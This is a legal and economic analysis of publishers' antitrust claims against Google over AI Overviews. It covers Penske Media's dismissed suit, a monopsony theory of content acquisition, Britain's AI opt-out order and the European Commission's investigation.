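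As a fallback, Penske cited its long history with Google and invoked the *Aspen Skiing* exception, which can apply when a company ends a voluntary course of dealing. Google answered that it had not ended any course of dealing. *Aspen Skiing* is also a poor fit because the ski company in that case gave up sales, whereas Penske alleged that Google earns more advertising revenue when people stay on its page.

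Penske's description of itself caused another difficulty. To avoid *Trinko*, Penske said it was a supplier to Google's search engine, "not a horizontal rival," but for its online publishing claims it said that AI Overviews competed with its magazines. Both can be true, just as a supermarket can buy a baker's biscuits and sell its own brand beside them. But the exception that Penske invoked as a fallback concerns dealings with rivals, so calling itself a supplier made that exception harder to use. Abu-Fadel reports the defense as Google's position and does not say whether Mehta accepted it.

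### Whether Penske could sue over competition in search

A company can lose money because of a monopoly and still lack antitrust standing. Suppose a bus company illegally drives its only competitor out of business. The competitor can sue, and so can passengers who then pay higher fares. The competitor's landlord loses a tenant but usually cannot sue, because his loss comes from the closure of a business and not from weaker competition for passengers.

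Penske claimed that it was harmed in two roles in the search market. As a supplier of content, it said, it received less than it would have in a competitive market. As a recipient of traffic (its brief says "purchaser"), it lost visits and the income they brought. It cited a February 2026 Ahrefs update that put the drop in clicks caused by AI Overviews at 58%.

Google argued that the price it paid for content concerned a separate input market, not the market in which search engines compete for users. Penske called these "two sides of the same market." To show that suppliers can sue over low prices, Penske cited *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft Foods* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit let milk producers sue cheese makers that had allegedly conspired to push prices down. The milk producers' loss came directly from the conspiracy they challenged, but for its monopoly maintenance claim, Penske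 also had to connect the low payment it received to the exclusion of other search engines.

Penske relied on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982) to supply that connection. Carol McCready's health insurer would not reimburse her for treatment by a psychologist, although it covered similar treatment by psychiatrists. She alleged that the insurer and psychiatrists had conspired to keep psychologists out of the market. The Supreme Court let her sue because refusing to reimburse patients like her was how the conspirators harmed psychologists. Penske argued that failing to pay publishers was likewise how Google harmed other search engines.

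The comparison only partly works. A patient who must pay a psychologist herself has a reason to see a psychiatrist instead, so denying reimbursement directly takes business from psychologists. Google's failure to pay Penske gives searchers no new reason to leave Bing. Other search engines are harmed only if Google's savings help it compete against them, which depends on the disputed cost theory.

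Penske also faced Mehta's March ruling that the newspaper publishers lacked standing over the search market. The Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* reports that he accepted even so that their harms "may very well be" the result of stifled competition there. Penske had said more than the newspapers about Google's power as a buyer, on which Singh and Scott Morton have built a separate theory. Judging from the March ruling, lack of standing would still be an unsurprising reason for dismissing Penske's monopoly maintenance claim.

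Google also called Penske's losses indirect and speculative. Penske answered that, for the unpaid content, nothing came between Google's alleged coercion and its failure to pay. The lost traffic involved more steps, since an AI Overview had to discourage a reader from clicking and the lost visit had to reduce Penske's revenue. Penske argued that courts had accepted much longer chains of causation and that no competitor of Google could claim these losses instead.

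### The alleged attempt to take over online publishing

Standing was less of an obstacle in online publishing, where Penske competes. Penske had to show that Google was using its power in search to gain an advantage in publishing, or even to monopolize it.

The difference between leveraging and attempted monopolization matters when a company uses a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another, but remains far from a monopoly there. Suppose a region's only railway reserves the best places in its stations for its own cafés and wins 20% of the region's coffee sales. A broad rule against leveraging might cover this, but a rule against attempted monopolization would not, because the railway is nowhere near a monopoly in coffee.

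Google argued that the Supreme Court had ruled out leveraging as a separate claim. Penske acknowledged that some courts had doubted such claims since *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), which requires a dangerous probability of monopoly in attempted monopolization cases. But it cited a 2018 decision from Mehta's court, in a dispute between cinemas, that still recognized leveraging. Penske also argued that its claim should proceed because a court had already found that Google unlawfully maintained the search monopoly it was now using.

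That argument helps establish Google's power in search but not the effect on publishing. In a footnote to *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said that a leveraging claim requires a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market. If Mehta followed that footnote, the leveraging claim, like the attempted monopolization claim, would have needed a properly defined publishing market, and a vague definition could have defeated both. That would explain the result, but the available accounts do not confirm it.

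For attempted monopolization, Penske also had to allege that Google specifically intended to monopolize online publishing. It pointed to Google's refusal to let publishers opt out of AI use alone, even though Google had described their position as a "forced choice." Penske alleged that Google tried to avoid drawing attention to that decision, and quoted a senior Google engineer's admission that direct answers "reduce search referral traffic." Google said this evidence showed only that it intended to give people more useful responses.

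The evidence suggests that Google knew publishers would be hurt. It is less clear whether Google wanted a monopoly in publishing. Penske alleged that Google was willing to destroy that market if this made its AI product the most powerful. But Google's AI answers draw on new articles, so it has some reason to want publishers to survive. A company may harm its suppliers to get their work cheaply, without planning to replace them.

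Penske also had to show that Google was dangerously close to succeeding. Google objected that Penske had not identified barriers that would keep new publishers out. Penske predicted that Google would create those barriers itself, since a new website cannot earn money if searchers read its work on Google's page. Penske added that future competitors would need expensive AI systems of their own. That second argument fits companies offering AI answers better than it fits a new film magazine, which needs readers but not necessarily a language model.

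### The disputed market for online publishing

How close a company is to a monopoly depends on which products are counted in its market. An antitrust market groups together products that customers regard as reasonable substitutes. The same company can look dominant in a narrowly defined market and small in a wide one.

Suppose a film website receives 6 million visits a month. Its share depends on which other websites belong in the market:

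| Proposed market | Total monthly visits | The website's share |
|---|---|---|
| Film news sites | 10 million | 60% |
| All entertainment sites | 40 million | 15% |
| All online publishers | 600 million | 1% |

The website has the same readers in every row. The right row depends on where those readers would go if the site became worse or more expensive. If most would choose another film site, counting gardening magazines in the market understates the site's power over people who want film news.

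Penske Media defined online publishing as "news articles, periodicals, reports, and other types of information" available online, excluding print. Google said this was too broad. Penske answered that any market's boundaries are somewhat fuzzy and that judges usually wait for evidence before setting them. It also argued that online publishers share particular skills, such as building websites, managing content and ranking well in search.

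The producers share those skills, but that doesn't show that readers would accept one kind of publication in place of another. A *Variety* review, a weather report and a guide to mortgage rates may all come from people who know how to run a website, but someone who wants one of them will seldom accept another. The phrase "other types of information" also leaves it unclear whether the market includes an encyclopedia, a company's help pages or a hobbyist's blog. That is consistent with the vagueness 久遠 reported, although the Japanese summary doesn't explain what Mehta found vague.

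Penske's figures did not supply a market share either. To show that Google's share was "significant," Penske relied on how often searches with an AI Overview end without a click and how many of those searches are requests for information. If, for example, 200 searches produce an AI Overview and 160 of them end without a click, the resulting 80% describes only what happened after those 200 searches. A share of online publishing would also have to count everyone who opened a newspaper's app, followed a link in a newsletter or went directly to *Rolling Stone*.

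A narrower market might have been easier to defend. Penske could have claimed that Google threatened competition in entertainment news, where *Variety*, *Deadline* and *The Hollywood Reporter* compete for many of the same readers. But Mehta had already rejected the newspapers' estimate of Google's share of online news, so Penske would still have needed a credible estimate of how often people used AI Overviews in place of those publications.

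In *Microsoft*, the trial judge found that Microsoft had attempted to monopolize web browsers, but the D.C. Circuit reversed because the government had neither properly defined the browser market nor shown that barriers protected it. Penske relied on the same part of the decision to argue that future barriers could be enough. Unlike the government, which lost after a full trial, Penske only had to get past the pleading stage. But it still had to describe a plausible market, and its definition included little that Mehta could measure.

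### The unjust enrichment claim

Penske's unjust enrichment claim under California law did not require a market definition. Penske had to show that Google received a benefit at Penske's expense and unjustly kept it. Penske said Google had made money from AI Overviews and raised its stock price by using articles on which Penske had spent heavily.

The parties disagreed about whether California recognizes unjust enrichment as a separate claim. Google said it does not, and Penske said Google relied on outdated cases. Google also cited *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which authors' unjust enrichment claim failed because they had not alleged that OpenAI obtained its benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request. Penske said its case was different because it had alleged coercion. Alternatively, it asked the court to treat the claim as one for restitution, meaning repayment of the gain, which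 Google accepted that California law allows.

According to 久遠, this state-law claim ended without Mehta deciding whether Google's gain was unjust under California law. Federal judges often decline to decide state-law claims once they have dismissed the federal claims in the same suit.

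## What the ruling leaves open to publishers and regulators

Abu-Fadel reported that Mehta was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but left economic harm from innovation to lawmakers. In *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, Montti (2026) interpreted the ruling as showing a gap between concern over abuse of monopoly power and what federal law covers.

A bill in Congress, the revived American Innovation and Choice Online Act, might narrow that gap. It would place special restrictions on a handful of large technology companies, and an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, criticizes it for singling them out. The version that stalled in 2022 would have limited how much a big platform could favor its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. To use such a rule against AI Overviews, a publisher would have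 to show that they are a product that competes with its articles. Google would presumably argue, as it did against Penske, that they are a feature of its search engine.

### An appeal or a new complaint

Penske and Chegg could ask the D.C. Circuit to reverse Mehta's ruling. The losing side in a private federal case normally has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal, so the deadline here was about 30 October. It is unconfirmed whether either company filed one. It is also unclear whether Mehta dismissed the suits with prejudice, as Google had asked, or left Penske free to amend its complaint.

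Appeals courts review this kind of dismissal afresh. The judges would take Penske's alleged facts as true, as Mehta had to, but would not have to defer to his conclusion that those facts showed only an expectation. That would help Penske most on the old exchange of content for traffic, where a judge could reasonably infer either an agreement or only an expectation.

A win on that point would revive only part of the case. The claim that Google ties AI Overviews to Search would stay dismissed unless the appeals court also accepted that they are separate products. Penske would also still need to define the publishing market more clearly for its attempted monopolization claim. Google could also defend the dismissal on grounds other than Mehta's, such as by arguing that the alleged exchange did not harm competition.

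Google's own appeal of the 2024 monopoly finding goes to the same court. If Google wins, publishers would have to prove its power in search themselves in every later case.

Penske may have a more limited option in state court. If Mehta dismissed the unjust enrichment claim only because the federal claims had failed, Penske could refile it in California, though it would still face the dispute over whether the state recognizes such a claim.

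### Google as a buyer of content

A new plaintiff could sue on a different theory. Singh stresses that Mehta rejected the theories the publishers put to him, "not every possible theory of harm." In their law review article, Singh and Scott Morton propose a case centered on Google's power as a buyer in the market where it acquires publishers' content. Penske had invoked that power mainly to explain why it could sue over competition in search.

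Singh and Scott Morton begin with Google's need for pages to index, which publishers have to supply because no other search engine can offer them nearly as many readers. They call Google's monopoly over searchers and its monopsony over publishers "two sides of the same coin." Mehta found a monopoly in supplying search, which is good evidence of power over publishers, but he made no finding about a market for publishers' content. Singh and Scott Morton therefore go too far when they write that a court has already found the monopsony.

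Google then uses this power to get the same pages for AI without paying. Singh and Scott Morton infer from publishers' behavior that many would refuse if they could. A Reuters Institute study found that 79% of top American news organizations had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but only 36% had used Google-Extended to block Google's AI use. The study suggests that some feared for their place in search, although Google had said the setting would not affect it. Other possible explanations in the study include ChatGPT's greater fame and the earlier release of OpenAI's crawler.

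According to an internal Google document, honoring publishers' opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training collection. This shows that publishers wanted to withhold a great deal of text. But a few very large sites could account for much of it, so the figure doesn't establish Singh and Scott Morton's conclusion that half of publishers had opted out.

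The next part of the argument is that a buyer who pushes prices below the competitive level eventually gets less of what it buys, because some suppliers stop producing. Suppose a magazine spends $400 on a guide to choosing a guitar. The guide earns $300 from readers who arrive through Google and $150 from everyone else, so the magazine makes $50. If an AI Overview takes away a third of the Google readers, income falls to $350, and the magazine stops writing such guides. If Google had to pay $60 to use the guide in its answers, the magazine would earn $410 and keep writing them.

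In this example, lost traffic causes the damage, and Google makes no payment that might have offset it. Singh and Scott Morton sometimes merge the two by treating traffic as the price Google pays, so that fewer visits amount to a price cut. Mehta would resist that description, since he wrote in the newspapers' case that Google does not pay for crawling, even in kind. The simpler claim, that the price of AI use is zero, avoids this problem.

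Estimates of the loss vary. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, found that referrals from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in 2025, compared with a year earlier. News sites lost 7% and other sites 14%. A more skeptical analysis by the marketing firm Graphite found that AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results by 35% but appear in only about 30% of searches. If those searches would otherwise have produced a typical number of clicks, the overall loss is about 10.5%, close to the trade body's median. Singh and Scott Morton cite much larger declines of 30% at CNN and 40% at Business Insider, though neither figure separates the effect of AI Overviews from other causes.

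Singh and Scott Morton also expect grounding to matter more than training in the long run, because an AI system has to keep fetching new articles to stay current. A publisher can count these fetches, so it could charge for each one. At one cent a fetch, a site whose articles Google fetched 5 million times in a month would receive $50,000. They argue that Google's policy closes off this income just as a market is forming.

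Their theory needs no agreement because they bring it under section 2. Google can impose a condition on publishers by itself, however they respond. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), which involved a sawmill accused of bidding up the price of logs to ruin a competitor, the Supreme Court applied similar standards to monopolists and monopsonists.

Singh and Scott Morton identify the tie between indexing and AI use as the exclusionary conduct, but the old Supreme Court definition of tying they quote begins with "an agreement by a party to sell," as Google would surely point out. A plaintiff could answer that section 2 covers a condition imposed by one firm, and that Mehta himself dismissed the tying claims for reasons such as the lack of separate products. That answer seems sound, but the theory is safest when a complaint describes Google's refusal to separate the two uses and does not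 rely on anything publishers supposedly accepted.

### Objections to the monopsony theory

Singh and Scott Morton concede that American law does not punish a firm merely for using monopoly power to charge too much or monopsony power to pay too little. A court would therefore ask whom Google's free use of content excludes. They point to publishers that close and to smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant, which they believe cannot get content on equally good terms. The claim about search engines conflicts with Mehta's remark in March that DuckDuckGo could acquire the newspapers' content just as Google did.

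The argument that harm to suppliers is enough relies on *Telecor v. Southwestern Bell* (2002). Southwestern Bell dominated payphones in Oklahoma and signed long contracts with the owners of the sites where the phones stood. The Tenth Circuit held that harm to those owners could support a section 2 claim without proof that callers paid more. This helps publishers show that their own harm counts. But the contracts in that case also kept other payphone companies out of good locations, whereas a publisher that lets Google use an article can still license it to someone else.

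A plaintiff would also have to define the market for content. Google's index holds magazine profiles, recipes, forum threads and hobbyists' blogs, and it is hard to say which of these a court should group together. Google's share would also be awkward to measure. Suppose AI companies fetch a group of publishers' articles 1,000 times in a day. Google makes 600 of the fetches and pays nothing, while its competitors make the other 400 and pay $4 in total. Google's share would be 60% if measured by fetches but zero if measured by spending.

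The theory partly avoids this difficulty by locating Google's power in acquiring pages for search, where it plainly dominates. But that works only if supplying pages for search is separate from supplying them for AI. In The Sling's *Google's AI Overview Extracts Value from Publishers Without Compensation*, Dilan Alma, a competition lawyer who supports the theory, considers this its main vulnerability. Google will argue that it runs one integrated pipeline, and Alma expects that requiring a clean boundary between the two will favor the party that can afford to contest every definition.

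Google's other defense is that AI Overviews make search better. One survey that Singh and Scott Morton cite gives this some support. In it, 70.6% of respondents thought Google Search was at least as good as before AI Overviews, and only 36.6% would turn them off. Singh and Scott Morton reply that a benefit to searchers cannot excuse harm to publishers. They cite *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the Supreme Court refused to let gains in one market justify a loss of competition in another.

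A later case, *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), complicates that reply. The Court considered merchants and cardholders together because every card payment involves both at once. Google could argue that searchers and publishers are likewise two sides of one service. Singh and Scott Morton answer that an AI Overview is not much like a card payment, since the user often reads it without dealing with any publisher. Their argument is stronger, but a judge who accepted the comparison would have to weigh the reader's convenience against the publisher's loss.

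Few plaintiffs reach that weighing. Singh and Scott Morton cite a study of rule of reason cases from 1999 to 2009 in which courts disposed of 97% at the first stage, where the plaintiff must show harm to competition. Any new suit would probably depend on whether losses to publishers count as such harm.

A white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that the test under competition law should be whether AI Overviews weaken competition among AI providers. Google can show its own AI answers to everyone who uses its search engine, while a company that offers only a chatbot has no comparable way to reach users. On this view, the proper plaintiffs are mostly Google's competitors rather than publishers.

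*Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but accepts the monopsony theory and urges AI companies to sue on it. Jing argues that Google gets content cheaply through its search monopoly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others have to compete for it without that advantage. A competitor that had lost business would have a more familiar kind of antitrust injury than Penske. But it would have to explain how much of its loss came from Google's free content rather than from Google's engineering or audience. AI companies that have themselves trained on pages without paying would also face awkward questions about it when they testified.

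### A suit by the government

Singh would prefer the government to bring the next case, because the antitrust agencies are better equipped for a new kind of monopolization claim on this scale. She proposed this two weeks after Mehta's ruling, his third dismissal of a publishers' suit in about seven months. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of our conference call on the antitrust case against AI Overviews*, she said the underlying complaint was not really new, since publishers had long objected to depending on Google and to how little they could see or control.

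Unlike Penske, the government wouldn't have to prove antitrust standing, and it could demand documents before filing a complaint. Penske had to rely largely on what had emerged from another case. A separate investigation could also produce the evidence on opt-outs that Mehta found lacking in 2025.

A government plaintiff would find the content market just as hard to define, however, and low payment still would not count as exclusion. Officials would also have to want to bring the case. American regulators had taken no action over Google's use of publishers' content when Singh and Scott Morton wrote their article.

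As a remedy in a successful suit, Singh and Scott Morton favor requiring Google to get each publisher's permission before using its pages for AI, with separate choices for separate uses. They also consider letting publishers bargain as a group or having a court or regulator set rates. Group bargaining would need legal protection because Google could accuse publishers of a conspiracy under section 1 if they agreed to withhold articles until it paid, and their agreement would be easy to prove.

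### Britain's rules and the European investigation

Regulators in Britain and the European Union can act without proving that Google made an agreement with anyone. They also have more freedom than American courts to address unfair terms.

| | Section 2 of the Sherman Act | British digital markets rules | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority or plaintiff must establish | Monopoly power and exclusionary conduct | That a company has "strategic market status" | Dominance and abuse |
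| How it treats unfair terms | Lawful unless they exclude competition | The regulator can set rules in advance | Can be an abuse in themselves |
| Possible outcome | Court orders and damages | Binding conduct requirements | Binding changes and fines |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Mehta has dismissed three publishers' suits | Google is putting a June order into effect | The Commission is investigating |

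Britain has gone furthest. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search, which allowed the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. 陳 (2026) reports in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* that the CMA called the rules the world's first regulatory opt-out for content used in AI search.

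The UK regulator requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI features and still appear in ordinary results. The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Discover feed on phones, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). A publisher can apply it to a single page or a whole directory, and Google may not get around it by taking the same material from another source. Alma describes the controls as covering training in general, while the two Chinese-language reports mention fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that has already been trained.

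The order also requires Google to explain how it uses search content for AI, give publishers figures on how people engage with that content, and credit sources with clear links. Google must not rank a publisher lower for opting out. It has nine months to comply, until early March 2027, and must publish a compliance report every six months. It began by testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites.

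The order forbids Google from making publishers choose between allowing AI use of their content and disappearing from search, which was Penske's central complaint, but it doesn't require Google to pay them. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). Alma doubts this, arguing in The Sling that the rules cover only opting out and leave the terms unchanged for everyone who stays.

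Opting out gives a publisher more bargaining power when Google can't easily replace its content. Suppose ten websites publish similar recipes for onion soup, and one opts out. Google can still write its AI Overview from the other nine, and the tenth site still loses readers who are satisfied with the summary. If all ten opted out, Google would have to negotiate or do without their recipes. A newspaper with an exclusive interview has more bargaining power, at least until other outlets report what was in it.

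The British order may also affect American lawsuits, because Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). Once an American publisher can refuse AI use and keep its place in search, it will struggle to argue that Google still makes one a condition of the other, though it could still seek damages for earlier years. In late August, Kint (2026), the head of Digital Content Next, insisted in *Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem* that leaving Google Search altogether was no real option. That is a good argument that the old arrangement was coercive, but a working opt-out limited to AI would largely answer it.

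The European Commission opened its investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them refuse. It is also examining Google's use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI. After Google announced an opt-out in June, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) suggested in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the replies might decide whether the measure is enough.

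European law forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair prices or trading conditions. In *United Brands* (1978), the leading case on prices, the court asked whether a company accused of charging too much for bananas had set a price that bore a reasonable relation to their economic value. Singh and Scott Morton would apply the same test to a buyer that pays too little. They would compare what Google pays, which is nothing, with what other AI companies pay for similar material.

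The outcome is uncertain, because the German and French competition authorities reached opposite conclusions in earlier disputes over excerpts in search results. After Germany gave publishers rights over news snippets in 2013, Google said it would show only their headlines unless they let it use the snippets for free. The publisher Axel Springer refused and recorded a 40% loss of traffic. The German authority nevertheless accepted Google's terms, reasoning that snippets benefited publishers, users and Google. In 2020 the French authority responded to a similar ultimatum by ordering Google to negotiate in good faith, and Google later made binding commitments to do so. The German reasoning would be hard to extend to AI Overviews, because the authority assumed that excerpts brought publishers more readers.

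French publishers are again among the most active. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. By August a press association had asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, citing a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October five French groups announced a complaint to the Commission. Their public statement contained no traffic figures, and they had not released the complaint itself (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission could impose binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. Its investigation was still open at the end of October.

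### Whether paid licenses would change the case

Google also has a pilot program that pays roughly 100 publishers. Before this, it had signed few licenses for AI use. Singh and Scott Morton list Reddit and the programmers' site Stack Overflow among the exceptions. A signed license would seem to provide the agreement that Penske lacked.

A paid license would certainly be an agreement, but a reciprocal dealing claim needs an agreement of a particular kind. Suppose Google pays a newspaper $2 million a year to use its articles in AI answers, and the contract does not mention search. That is an ordinary purchase of content. If the contract also said that Google would keep the newspaper in its index only while the license lasted, it would link two trades and look much more like the arrangement Penske alleged, so Google's lawyers have good reason to leave that term out.

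The newspaper's contract with Google also would not show that Google had agreed to anything with Penske. But a price for AI use would make Penske's losses easier to calculate, and separate payment would support Singh's claim that indexing and AI use are different things. Google would have difficulty arguing that nobody buys AI use on its own while buying it from 100 publishers.

Whether payments weakened a claim of coercion would depend on their terms. Google could present them as proof that publishers can bargain. That would be persuasive if publishers could refuse the money, keep their articles out of AI Overviews and remain in search. If Google would use the articles anyway, a publisher would accept almost any sum, since the alternative would be no payment at all. A newspaper that received $200,000 from Google and $2 million from a smaller AI company for similar rights would have some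 evidence of monopsony, provided the two companies used its work to a similar extent.

Publishers outside the program have a different worry. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* puts the new licenses in the context of publishers' long dependence on Google. Selective licensing could deepen that dependence. If Google wrote its AI Overviews entirely from licensed articles, an unlicensed magazine would lose readers to the summaries but could not complain that Google had used its work without paying. ICLE gives this as an example of where antitrust law offers publishers little or no basis for intervention.
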